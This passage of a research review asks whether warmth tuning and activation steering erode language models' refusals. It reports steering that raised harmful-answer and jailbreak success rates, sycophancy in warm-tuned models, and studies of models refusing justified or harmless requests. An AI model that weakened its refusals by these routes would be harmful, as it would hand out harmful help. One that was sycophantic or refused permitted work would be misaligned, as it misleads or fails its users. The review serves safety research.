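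Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, came close to testing this with JSON, a format programs use to exchange data. They found a steering direction by averaging the difference between a model's activations on requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. Steering along it raised the share of valid JSON answers, from 61% to 74% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example. It also raised that model's rate of harmful answers to 400 plain HarmBench requests from 0% to 11.5%.

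The researchers also steered models towards compliance, using a direction that separated compliant openings from refusals of harmless instructions. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. The result is less surprising, since a direction made by contrasting compliance with refusal should reduce refusal.

Steering for JSON also made disguised requests more successful. One automated jailbreak method succeeded on 77% of requests against the unsteered Llama-2 and on almost 89% against the JSON-steered version. Success rates for two other methods rose from 10% to 14% and from 20% to 26%, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the increases are just two and three extra successes and could easily be chance.

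A file format may matter because it changes how a reply begins. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most for the first few words of a reply and much less after that. A JSON answer starts with a bracket instead of "I'm sorry", and a reply that begins as data tends to continue as data. Sun and colleagues explained the effect of arousal similarly, saying that steering makes refusal words less likely to come first. If this explanation is right, any style that changes how replies begin could weaken refusal, including a warm one that always opens with reassurance.

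The researchers also report that steering moved the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, 58% of harmful prompts crossed to the harmless side under JSON steering. Such maps distort distances, so the figure is only a rough indication.

### When a direction overlaps with refusal

Not every direction weakens refusal. The nine random directions that Sun and colleagues tried in Llama had almost no effect, and some meaningful directions make models safer. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* provides the best evidence on what distinguishes the directions that weaken refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters along nine directions, each for a trait such as sycophancy, openness or a survival instinct. They found each direction by comparing the model's activations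 on two answers to the same multiple-choice question, one that showed the trait and one that didn't.

They then measured the attack success rate on 100 harmful requests, asked plainly and with two simple kinds of jailbreak. The effect of steering ranged from a rise of 57 percentage points to a fall of 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the rate, while steering towards coordinating with other AI systems or towards opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it. Steering the opposite way roughly reversed these effects.

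The changes were usually below 15 points for plain requests and often above 30 for disguised ones. A steered model may therefore look fairly safe on a standard test of harmful compliance but be much easier to jailbreak than before.

The meaning of a trait is a poor guide to its effect, since there is no obvious reason why hostility to gay rights should protect against jailbreaks. Li and colleagues argue that geometry matters more. They measured how far each steering direction v points the same way as the refusal direction r, using the cosine of the angle between them:

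cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (|v| |r|)

The cosine between a steering direction and the refusal direction is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In a toy model with two activations and a refusal direction of (0, 1), a steering direction of (3, −4) has a cosine of −4/5, or −0.8, with the refusal direction. Steering that way would push the model strongly away from refusing, whatever other effects it had.

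The sycophancy directions had negative cosines with refusal, and the directions that made models safer had positive ones. To test this more precisely, the researchers calculated how quickly the attack success rate rose as they steered harder in each direction, then fitted a straight line to predict that rate of increase from the cosine. The table gives R², the share of the variation between directions that the line accounts for.

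| Model | Plain requests | First kind of jailbreak | Second kind of jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The researchers emphasise the first kind of jailbreak, where R² is at least 0.85 in five of the six models. The exception, Qwen 3B, fits the pattern reasonably well in the other two columns. Each line is fitted to only nine directions, so one or two extreme ones could strongly affect it, but the result is fairly consistent across models.

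Larger models were more sensitive to the overlap. When two directions' cosines differed by only 0.1, attack success differed by about 19 points per unit of steering strength in Qwen 32B, compared with about 4 points in Llama 7B.

A correlation doesn't show that the overlap causes the damage, so the researchers removed the overlap. In the toy model, this would turn (3, −4) into (3, 0), which leaves the rest of the direction intact. The average effect of steering on attack success then shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. If the overlap explained the whole effect, removing it should have eliminated the effect.

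So the overlap predicts which directions are dangerous much better than it explains why they are. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, of which they removed one, or that later layers may restore what they removed. Another possibility is that directions opposed to refusal tend to share something else, such as a general readiness to go along with the user, which would remain after the overlap was removed.

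None of the nine directions represented warmth. Sycophancy was the closest. Steering Claude towards love made it more sycophantic, so a warmth direction might also point away from refusal. But the emotional dimensions in Sun and colleagues' Llama model were nearly at right angles to its refusal direction, although steering for arousal still affected refusals.

### Warmth and compliance inside the model

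Cheung and Yang measured how close a model's warmth direction is to its compliance direction. They reason that if the two are close, any training that makes the model warmer will also make it more compliant. They built the warmth direction by contrasting 100 emotionally supportive exchanges with 100 flat ones, and the compliance direction by contrasting 100 AdvBench requests that the original Llama had answered with 54 that it had refused. The table gives the average absolute value of the cosine between the two directions.

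| Version | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.846 | 0.074 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| After warmth training | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| After training designed to be safer | 0.026 | 0.051 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

These figures give little support to the idea that warmth and compliance go together, because the cosine is close to zero in three of the four original models. For comparison, two random directions in 4,000 dimensions, roughly the size of most of these models' activations, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.013. The table also doesn't show the sign, so a value of 0.05 could be −0.05, which would mean that warmth points slightly away from compliance.

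Llama's 0.846 is very high, but Llama had hardly learned to refuse. It was also the only one of the four models whose safety did not decline in any of the warmth experiments. If a close link between warmth and compliance made warmth training dangerous, Llama's safety should have declined most.

The cosine also fell in every model after ordinary warmth training, which contradicts Cheung and Yang's statement in their discussion that training on warm, compliant dialogue tightens the link between the two. The version designed to be safer had a lower cosine than the warm version in three models, but by 0.004 at most, and it had a higher one in Qwen.

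Another problem is that the compliance direction may not represent compliance in Qwen at all. The researchers used the same requests for all four models and sorted them by how Llama had responded, but Qwen would presumably have refused many of the requests that Llama answered. Cheung and Yang rightly call these results exploratory. A better analysis would have a judge read each model's replies, sort the requests separately for each model, and keep the sign.

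### The missing control

Separating the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning in general requires training several copies of a model on the same conversations and varying only the tone. One copy would learn from warm rewrites, one from cold rewrites and one from neutral rewrites, in which the rewriting model rewords each reply without making it friendlier or colder. The neutral copy is necessary because rewriting can itself change a text, and because cold replies also depart from a chatbot's usual manner. All three sets of rewrites should contain the same refusals, in the appropriate tone, and the training settings should be identical.

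The results would then distinguish explanations that a comparison between warm and original models cannot:

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| All three copies refuse less than the original, by similar amounts | Fine-tuning in general |
| The warm copy refuses less than the neutral and cold ones | Warmth |
| The warm and cold copies both refuse less than the neutral one | Any marked change of style |
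| All three refuse as often as the original | None needed: training of this kind leaves refusal intact |

The scoring needs as much care as the training. Searching for phrases isn't enough, and even a judge model may misclassify a friendly opening as willingness to help. The judge should therefore assess whether a reply contains usable harmful help, whatever its tone. As a safeguard, another model could strip the tone from every reply before the judge scores it, and people could check a sample of replies from each copy.

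The test should also use roughly 1,000 requests per copy, about twice as many as AdvBench contains, to have a good chance of detecting a rise in unsafe answers from 5% to 8%. It should include disguised requests as well as plain ones, because steering affected the disguised ones much more in Li and colleagues' experiment.

No team appears to have published this experiment by early December 2026, though three have done parts of it. Shi and colleagues compared warm replies with unaltered ones and used a judge, but had no cold copy. Cheung and Yang had neither a cold copy nor one trained on completely unaltered conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues trained both warm and cold copies and compared their accuracy, but the AdvBench results in the earlier version of their paper cover only the original and warm models.

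That version does include one three-way comparison, of how often the models declined to answer factual questions:

| Model and questions | Original | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, conspiracy theories | 67 | 12 | 6 |
| Llama-70B, medicine | 633 | 50 | 710 |
| Llama-70B, general knowledge | 18 | 80 | 30 |
| Qwen-32B, conspiracy theories | 1 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen-32B, medicine | 32 | 64 | 20 |
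| Qwen-32B, general knowledge | 7 | 93 | 9 |

In five of the six rows, the cold copy stayed much closer to the original than the warm copy in how often it refused, which suggests that tone had some effect of its own. But on conspiracy theories, Llama-70B refused far less often after either kind of training, so warmth can't be the reason for that drop. Most of these requests are also not harmful, and the counts come from a phrase search, which can misclassify warmly worded replies.

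The Oxford researchers could supply much of the missing evidence with little work. If they still have the copies they tuned to be cold, they need only give them the 520 AdvBench requests and have a judge read the replies.

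## Whether the human explanation carries over to models

The evidence on people gives fair support to the first premise of the argument from mood, that happy people tend to scrutinise messages less. The argument also assumes that warmth tuning gives a model something that works like a good mood, which only indirect evidence supports. Its remaining premise, that refusing harmful requests depends on scrutiny, is doubtful for the blunt requests that researchers mostly test, but more plausible for requests that come with an excuse.

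### Sounding warm and being in a good mood

A person's mood affects things that have nothing to do with its cause. Someone who has just written about a happy event, for example, evaluates an argument about student fees less carefully. This explanation would carry over to a model only if warmth training produced an internal state with similarly wide effects. But a model could learn to write "that sounds exhausting" without such a state, just as it might learn to write in rhyme.

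In a summary of their research on Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues explain why a model might have such states. Developers train models to act like a character with human-like traits, and models form general representations of the ideas behind their actions. They may then naturally develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology. To predict what a cheerful person writes next, a model would need to predict what that person overlooks as well as their cheerful tone.

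These states may be too brief to count as moods. According to the commentary *AI Doesn't Need Feelings to Have a Temperament*, the research on Claude describes the model's emotion representations as "locally scoped", meaning they track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. But fine-tuning changes a model permanently, and a state that lasts for one sentence could work much like a lasting mood if the training brings it back in every sentence.

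### Choosing between two meaningless zones

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) is the most direct test of whether pleasantness inside a model guides its later behaviour. Berg and Kaiser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. They then computed a valence direction by subtracting a model's average activation on the unpleasant passages from its average on the pleasant ones.

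Next, they told the model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and asked it to describe its experience there. The model "visited" each zone six times. The researchers steered it along the valence direction during its visits to one zone but not the other. They then switched the steering off, asked which zone the model would continue in, and calculated its preference:

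m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

A value of 0 means no preference, and 1.1 means the model is about three times as likely to name the steered zone.

Pleasant steering made a zone more popular and unpleasant steering made it less popular, but this alone shows little because the steering also affected the descriptions. A model steered towards dread writes about flickering lights and crushing silence, which would lead any reader to choose the other zone. So Berg and Kaiser ran a second version in which the model wrote all its descriptions without steering and was steered only while it reprocessed the finished text. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them later. The steering altered those stored results without changing any visible words. The model's preference still shifted in proportion to the strength of the steering.

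The effect was robust in five of the seven models, which had between 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. Random directions of the same strength and directions for ideas such as large versus small had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone the model would rather avoid, the effect reversed, so the steering had not merely made one zone's name more likely to appear. Most models could still repeat an earlier description accurately, which suggests that the steering had not disrupted their record of the text.

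These results are good evidence that an emotional state in a model can affect more than the tone of its writing. However, the experiment detects a pleasant association with one place, not a general mood. It compares two zones within one conversation, so the effect of a good mood that made both more attractive would cancel out.

The association can also form from someone else's visits. When the descriptions were about a visitor called Maya, steering during her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering during its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. Steering also shifted the model's predictions about a third person who had never been to either zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the state mainly becomes a value attached to the zone, which applies to whoever is choosing.

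They also did not study persona training or make any model warmer, and the zone choices did not involve weighing a reason or refusing a request. Their findings about when the effect develops are still relevant. They compared copies of one model, OLMo-2-32B, from successive stages of its training. Hidden valence hardly affected the choices of the copy that had only learned to predict text. The effect was still small after training on example replies, and it emerged mainly during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of replies which one is better. The valence direction existed from the start and barely changed.

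Warmth fine-tuning trains a model on example replies, and that kind of training had little effect here. But the models in the Oxford experiment were finished assistants that had presumably already been through preference training, so they may already have had a link between valence and behaviour. It is still unknown whether learning to write warmly moves a model towards the pleasant end of the valence direction.

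A researcher could check this by giving the original and warm copies the same request and comparing their activations along a valence direction as they process it, before either begins its reply. The timing matters because the first premise is about people who receive messages. Nobody appears to have published this measurement as of early December 2026.

### How a good mood might lower a model's scrutiny

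Even if warmth training did put a model in a pleasant state, some mechanism would have to link that state to poorer scrutiny. Psychologists have proposed four explanations for this link in people, and each has a possible counterpart in models.

**Reduced capacity** is the least promising explanation, because a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word whatever the tone. The best argument for it is that some models reason in writing before they answer, and words of comfort might take up space they could have used for reasoning. But most of the warm Oxford models kept their scores on standard tests of ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* also describes inputs optimised to make models behave as though they were happier, which did not reduce their capabilities.

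The idea that **a good mood signals safety** has a closer counterpart in models. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained models in a maze with rewards and punishments. The training drew on an existing direction in the models that works like an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* reports that steering along this direction changed a model's confidence and how often it went back to reconsider a step. This is the nearest known counterpart to a mood that affects how carefully someone thinks. However, the estimate concerns the model's own progress, and a model can be doing well at its task while a user is lying to it. Learning to sound affectionate is also different from learning to expect success.

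**Mood protection** would require a model to act to keep a pleasant state. Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo tools for applying or removing an unexplained "adjustment", which was steering along the valence direction. The model removed strongly unpleasant steering on about 35% of turns and half-strength unpleasant steering on about 21%. It removed random steering on about 7% and pleasant steering on 4% to 5%. So it tended to escape the unpleasant state but showed little sign of seeking the pleasant one. After strongly pleasant steering, it chose to apply more in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% after no steering, a difference that could easily be chance.

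It is also unclear whether mood protection would make a warm model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests. Asked to help defraud pensioners, the model might refuse to avoid thinking about something unpleasant, or comply to avoid an argument with the user.

On the **endorsement** account, a good mood strengthens whichever response is already dominant. This could apply to models, since developers train them to refuse harmful requests by default. The account predicts that warmth training will increase refusal in models that mostly refuse and compliance in models that mostly comply. In Cheung and Yang's plain test, training on warm ShareGPT replies had the opposite effect. SmolLM3 and Qwen, which had refused most requests, refused fewer, while Llama and Mistral, which had complied with most, complied with fewer. Their phrase search is too unreliable for this result to count heavily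 against the account. A more serious problem is that the dominant response is hard to identify in advance, because it might be refusing harmful requests or pleasing the user.

### Blatant requests and borderline ones

The third premise, that refusing harmful requests depends on scrutiny, is weakest for blatant requests, which a model only has to recognise.

The wording of refusals suggests that refusing can be automatic. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also used templates that varied little. The Oxford researchers tested these three models. Stock wording gives no sign of careful thought, though it doesn't rule it out. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons.

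Borderline requests require more judgement. In cybersecurity, the same help can let one person defend a network and another attack it, so *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model cannot decide by topic alone. The model may also have to consider whether the user's explanation is credible. If warmth did lower scrutiny, it would probably do its damage on requests like these.

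AdvBench measures recognition, as does Cheung and Yang's plain test, while some of the attack-style prompts in their mixed test call for more judgement. But a model could get a perfect score on any of these tests by refusing everything, so they can't show whether it distinguishes good reasons from bad ones. A persuasion experiment that uses only weak arguments has the same limitation.

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) did include good reasons. In each of its 1,290 cases, a user wants help getting round a rule. In the control cases, the rule is fair and properly applied. In the others, the user has a good reason to break it, for example because whoever imposed it had no right to. Eighteen model configurations from seven families responded to the cases, and GPT-5.4 judged the responses.

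The models helped in 24.6% of the justified cases and 4.2% of the control cases, so a good reason made them more likely to help, but they usually refused either way. The user's reason made less difference on risky subjects. The gap between justified and control cases was 9.2 percentage points when helping required potentially dangerous knowledge and 33.3 points when it did not.

In 57.5% of the justified cases, the models discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, and more than half of their refusals in those cases included such a discussion. Human reviewers thought the judge was too ready to find one. If a model examines the user's reason and refuses regardless, its refusal doesn't depend much on the examination, so reducing its scrutiny would change little. This counts against the third premise even for some requests that do call for judgement.

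### Varying the justification

*Blind Refusal* did not test warm models. A better experiment would adapt the method psychologists used to measure scrutiny in people. Researchers would give a warm model and the model it was tuned from the same borderline request, sometimes with a strong justification and sometimes with a weak one.

Suppose that a user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet. In the strong version, she is the executor of her late father's estate, the cabinet was his, and his will is inside. In the weak version, she needs to open it because she wants to see what it contains. The measure of scrutiny is again a gap:

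gap = rate of help with the strong justification − rate of help with the weak one

If warmth lowers scrutiny, the gap should be smaller in the warm model. If warmth instead makes the model more willing in general, both rates should rise by the same amount. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model (invented figures) | Strong justification | Weak justification | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
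| Original | 70% | 30% | 40 points | 50% |
| Warm, and scrutinising less | 55% | 45% | 10 points | 50% |
| Warm, and more willing in general | 85% | 45% | 40 points | 65% |

As in the persuasion experiments, a test with only weak justifications could not distinguish the two warm models. A real model might change in both ways.

An experiment on whether warmth tuning makes a model scrutinize justifications less has to use requests serious enough for the justification to matter. Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people would accept fairly empty excuses for small inconveniences. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), Langer's group proposed that people consider an explanation carefully only when something prompts them to. If the model already ignored the justification before warmth tuning, the experiment can't show whether warmth lowered its scrutiny.

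The original model should also grant about half of the requests, because otherwise the result can depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or odds. In *Blind Refusal*, for example, Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of the justified cases and 33.5% of the control cases. Pattison and colleagues call it more permissive but no more discriminating, yet its gap of 24.5 points is slightly larger than the 20-point gap for all the models together. Comparing odds gives the opposite result, since a good reason multiplied the odds of getting help by about 2.7 for Grok-4 and about 7.4 for all the models. The two measures disagree because most models hardly ever helped in the control cases. They would agree much better if help were neither very rare nor almost certain.

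With rates like those in the table, the researchers would need roughly 700 replies in each of the four conditions to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point fall in the gap. Testing a copy tuned to be cold would show whether any change was specific to warmth.

Two additions would make the comparison with people closer. After replying, each model could rate how convincing the justification was. A warm model might rate a weak reason as weak but reply much as it would to a strong one, like the happy women in the fees experiment. The researchers could also tell the models to judge the justification before answering. This instruction widened the difference between happy women's responses to strong and weak reasons, so it should do the same for a warm model if the human explanation applies.

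No study appears to have run this experiment on warm and original models by early December 2026.

### Mood or learned association

The rival co-occurrence account is that models learned from human text that warmth and giving way go together. It overlaps with the mood account, because a model's emotion representations also come largely from human text. A "good mood" in a model would therefore itself be a set of learned associations, including how cheerful people treat dubious claims. In the mood account, a pleasant state triggers giving way, whoever the user is, while in the co-occurrence account the trigger is a friendly manner towards the particular user.

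Ibrahim and colleagues' results on emotional messages favour the co-occurrence explanation over one based on mood. The user's sadness had the largest effect of any context, making the warm models less careful, while happiness made no significant difference. If models picked up the mood of what they read, a sad user should have made the warm models more careful and a happy user less careful. Co-occurrence could explain the result, because people are often gentlest with a friend in distress, and a model that learned warmth from their writing might copy this.

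The mood account also doesn't easily explain why warmth training reduced accuracy less when users admired the model. If anything a user writes could put a model in a good mood, praise seems likely to. People may find it easier to correct somebody who defers to them, which would fit the co-occurrence account.

This evidence is limited because sadness had a large effect in only three of the five models, and it did so even when the user had stated no belief for the model to defer to. The co-occurrence account can explain the mistakes in those cases only if friendly conversation is also less accurate than other writing, which is plausible but untested.

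Models tuned for warmth became more sycophantic but refused blunt harmful requests about as often as before. Both accounts can explain this, so it doesn't help to decide between them. The co-occurrence account fits because warm people often let a friend's mistake pass but seldom help to plan a fraud. The mood account fits because blunt requests need little scrutiny to recognize as harmful.

The best evidence for the mood account is the 2023 experiment in which steering a model towards happiness made it comply with requests it had refused. But the steered model also wrote that it was thrilled to help, so it had become friendlier to the user as well as happier. Later experiments don't show a consistent effect of happiness. Sun and colleagues explain the effects of emotional steering partly by the words that typically open a refusal, which doesn't require the model to examine requests less carefully.

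Research on ordinary persuasion gives the co-occurrence account some indirect support. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found that familiar social cues raised three reasoning models' compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. They think the most likely cause is patterns learned from human text and reinforced by human feedback.

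It is less clear when models learn to associate warmth with giving way. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that they may learn it from human conversations, where warmth and honesty often conflict, and from preference training, where raters may reward warmth over correctness. Berg and Kaiser found that valence hardly affected choices before preference training. This is weak evidence that the ratings matter more, because choosing a zone is very different from agreeing with a false belief. Researchers could test whether the ratings matter by warmth-tuning copies of OLMo from before and after preference training. If both became equally sycophantic, the ratings would not be necessary for the association.

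On present evidence, co-occurrence explains the rise in sycophancy better than the idea that warmth works like a good mood. The tests with better scoring found little or no change in harmful compliance, so there is not yet much of an effect to explain there. The choice between the two explanations would matter more for borderline and disguised requests, where they suggest different remedies. If the model has learned to associate warmth with compliance, training on examples of warm people saying no should weaken that association. If warmth works like a good mood, those examples might teach the model to decline blatant requests kindly but leave it careless about doubtful ones.

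## Training a model to refuse warmly

If models have learned from human text that warm people tend to give in, the obvious remedy is to train them on examples of warm people who don't. Several teams have tried this or something close to it, with some success in getting models to disagree kindly. But nobody has yet shown convincingly that a model trained this way refuses harmful requests as reliably as it did before.

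### What counts as a warm refusal

A warm refusal makes it clear that the model won't give the harmful help, in words that lead the reader to infer friendly intent. A curt refusal is just as clear but makes no effort to seem friendly. An evasion withholds the help without saying so, for example by changing the subject. Suppose that a user asks for a telephone script for talking pensioners out of their PINs:

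| Kind of reply | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Curt refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Warm refusal | "I won't write this, because whoever picks up could lose their savings. If you're short of money yourself, I'd be glad to go through what support you can get." |
| Evasion | "Phone calls can be so nerve-racking! Shall we work on your confidence?" |

An evasion does no immediate harm, but the user may think the model misunderstood and explain the request again. Researchers don't always separate evasions from refusals. The instructions for human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), for instance, count a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. That is reasonable for measuring whether a model disclosed the information, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned to refuse explicitly.

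A warm refusal doesn't need an apology. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those released by early 2026 did so in 0–4%. It also suggests that models could be more compassionate and less judgemental when they refuse requests related to self-harm, which is a reason to want warm refusals even if warmth doesn't affect safety.

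### Blunt users and calming replies

Cheung and Yang tried to break the link between warmth and compliance by making the user, rather than the model, disagreeable. They call this method low-agreeableness conditioning.

Cheung and Yang chose the trait in a pilot, sorting an existing collection of conversations into ten groups, high and low on each of five personality traits, and training a copy of Llama on each group. The copy trained on conversations with disagreeable users gave the fewest unsafe answers. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, because the same model and test reappear in their main experiments. This Llama had also hardly learned to refuse before the pilot, so the pilot may have identified the conversations that best teach refusal, which aren't necessarily the ones that best preserve it.

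The main method has four steps:

1. Take an exchange from ShareGPT.
2. Have GPT-4o rewrite the user's message to be blunt, sceptical and resistant to social pressure, while still asking for the same thing.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's reply to suit the new message, in a warm and calming tone that doesn't mirror any hostility.
4. Fine-tune the model on 3,069 of these rewritten exchanges.

For example, "Could you explain compound interest?" might become "Explain compound interest, and skip the waffle", and the reply might begin "Fair enough, I'll keep it short." The model is then trained on a warm speaker who stays steady with a difficult person. But the chatbot still does what the user asked, so the training teaches the model to stay warm with difficult users more clearly than it teaches it to stay warm while refusing.

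### Which half of the rewriting did the work

The copies trained on blunt user messages and ChatGPT's unaltered replies show the effect of the first half of the rewriting alone. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on Cheung and Yang's plain test.

| Training | SmolLM3 | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm replies only | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
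| Blunt users only | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| Blunt users and calming replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

Training on conversations in which only the users were blunt produced the lowest rate in every model except Mistral. It is unclear whether the bluntness was responsible, because no copy was trained on completely unaltered conversations.

However, blunt users alone did not reliably make the models warmer. The next table shows how each model's warmth score changed, on a measure like the one the Oxford researchers used.

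| Training | SmolLM3 | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm replies only | +0.008 | +0.030 | +0.012 | +0.028 |
| Blunt users only | +0.009 | +0.004 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
| Blunt users and calming replies | +0.009 | +0.017 | +0.022 | +0.013 |

With the calming replies added, all four models became warmer than their originals. In SmolLM3, though, training with blunt users alone had already added as much warmth, and the calming replies only raised the rate of unsafe answers by 24 points. In Llama and Mistral, the full method added only about half as much warmth as ordinary warmth training did, which may explain part of its safety advantage in those models.

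The warmth score may be unreliable. Shi and colleagues had people rate the empathy of different replies to the same question, then checked whether automatic scores ranked pairs of replies the same way. The type of score used to measure warmth agreed with people only 31% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Empathy isn't quite the same as warmth, and raters in the Oxford experiment did find the warm models warmer, but small differences in the score probably mean little.

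Cheung and Yang tested whether the full method was safer than ordinary warmth training, using a significance threshold of 0.0125 to account for testing four models. On the plain test, only Llama's improvement met the threshold (p < 0.001). Mistral (p = 0.014) and SmolLM3 (p = 0.022) narrowly missed it, and Qwen (p = 0.059) missed it by more. On the mixed test, SmolLM3 and Llama met the threshold.

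The full method also reduced MMLU scores by 1.5 points in Qwen, 2.1 in SmolLM3, 2.4 in Mistral and 3.9 in Llama. Without MMLU scores for the copies trained only on warm replies, it is unclear whether the method itself caused this loss or any fine-tuning with these settings would have.

### Claims that go further than the figures

The full method did not improve results on both tests in all four models, although Cheung and Yang write that it did. On the plain test, SmolLM3's rate of unsafe answers was 4.3 points higher than the original model's and Qwen's was 1.0 point higher, though chance could explain both differences. On the mixed test, 37.7% of Qwen's answers were unsafe with the full method, compared with 32.1% after ordinary warmth training.

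The results on mental health conversations are more consistent. The full method produced fewer unsafe answers than ordinary warmth training in all eight comparisons, and five of the differences met the stricter threshold. But it did not always leave a model as safe as the original. With the full method, Qwen still gave unsafe answers to 66% of plain requests, compared with 51% before any training.

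They also say that safety emerged from the style of conversation alone, without safety labels or explicit refusals in the source data. Yet they instructed GPT-4o, when it wrote the calming replies, to "refuse harmful requests when needed" and to avoid agreeing with unsafe framing. Their instructions for ordinary warm replies included neither point. The method therefore uses a safety signal, supplied by a model that its developer had already trained to refuse. That signal can't explain everything, since the copies trained only on conversations with blunt users did well without it. However, the replies in those conversations came from ChatGPT, which had also had safety training.

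Some of the sample "refusals" are evasions. Asked how to torture someone, the model trained with the full method replies that it isn't sure what the user means and would be happy to help if they explained. Asked for advice on approaching minors, it apologises for not being an expert in that field. Both replies open with "I'm really sorry", so a search for stock phrases would count them as refusals. They are better than the warm model's detailed answers, but a model that offers to help once the user explains has not learned to refuse warmly.

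### Training on the refusals themselves

A more direct approach is to train the model on warm refusals written by hand. For *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) collected 8,019 prompts about self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They paired each with one of 14 handwritten replies based on methods that psychologists use in crises. Each reply declines supportively, suggests a calming or self-help step, points to outside help and closes with encouragement.

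They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on most of these pairs. They also gave the original model a system prompt that described the same structure. The table compares the results on two public sets of requests.

| Measure | Original | Warm-refusal prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench: harmful requests answered | 17.1% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| SORRY-Bench: reworded requests answered | 25.4% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
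| XSTest: unsafe requests refused | 59.0% | 78.5% | 17.0% |
| XSTest: harmless requests refused | 13.2% | 24.0% | 3.6% |

The fine-tuned model looks perfectly safe on SORRY-Bench but much less safe than the original on XSTest. Barmina and colleagues suggest that it learned to refuse only in the five areas they trained. But many of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories of harm fall outside those areas, so narrow training doesn't easily explain the disagreement. The difference in scoring might. The SORRY-Bench judge checks whether a reply fulfils the request, while the XSTest judge classifies replies as refusals or compliance. A supportive reply that gives no harmful help but doesn't clearly refuse could therefore count as safe on SORRY-Bench and unsafe on XSTest. Someone would have to read the replies to find out whether this happened.

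The fine-tuned model also applied its script too widely, sometimes treating factual or harmless messages as crises. Its average relevance score fell from 3.9 to 3.4 out of 5. This isn't surprising, since it had only 14 replies to learn from. The prompted model adapted better to each user and scored 4.5, but it refused nearly twice as many harmless requests as the original. Its lower rate on plain SORRY-Bench requests also had little to do with warmth, because a generic prompt to be a helpful assistant reduced the rate just as much, to 13.2%.

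A developer may not need many safety examples to preserve refusal. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), further training on chemistry material weakened jailbreak resistance in every model, and mixing in 5% safety data restored it. That experiment didn't involve warmth training, but it suggests that a developer could guard against a similar loss by including a small share of warm refusals, written individually and covering varied kinds of harm.

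### Disagreeing without turning cold

Other researchers have tried to reduce sycophancy, a different problem from refusal that raises the same question of tone. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user put pressure on eight recent models in conversations with five replies each. A judge model then gave separate scores for sycophancy and coldness. Coldness meant ignoring or distorting the user's feelings or overriding their choices.

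A system prompt that demanded accuracy cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4% of conversations but raised its coldness failures from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth cut sycophancy failures to 24.9% and coldness failures to 0.9%. The three other models that received this prompt showed the same pattern. So models can disagree warmly when told to, though less reliably than they can disagree coldly. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

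Shi and colleagues trained models to vary their tone by task. The training replies were warm for emotional support, professional for medicine and safety, direct for mathematics, logic and law, and firm when the user invited sycophancy. Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, and the gains in Qwen3 and DeepSeek were under two points. All three models still gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time. The share of safe answers rose from 81% to 89% in Llama but fell from 93% to 85% in Qwen3 and from 90% to 87% in DeepSeek.

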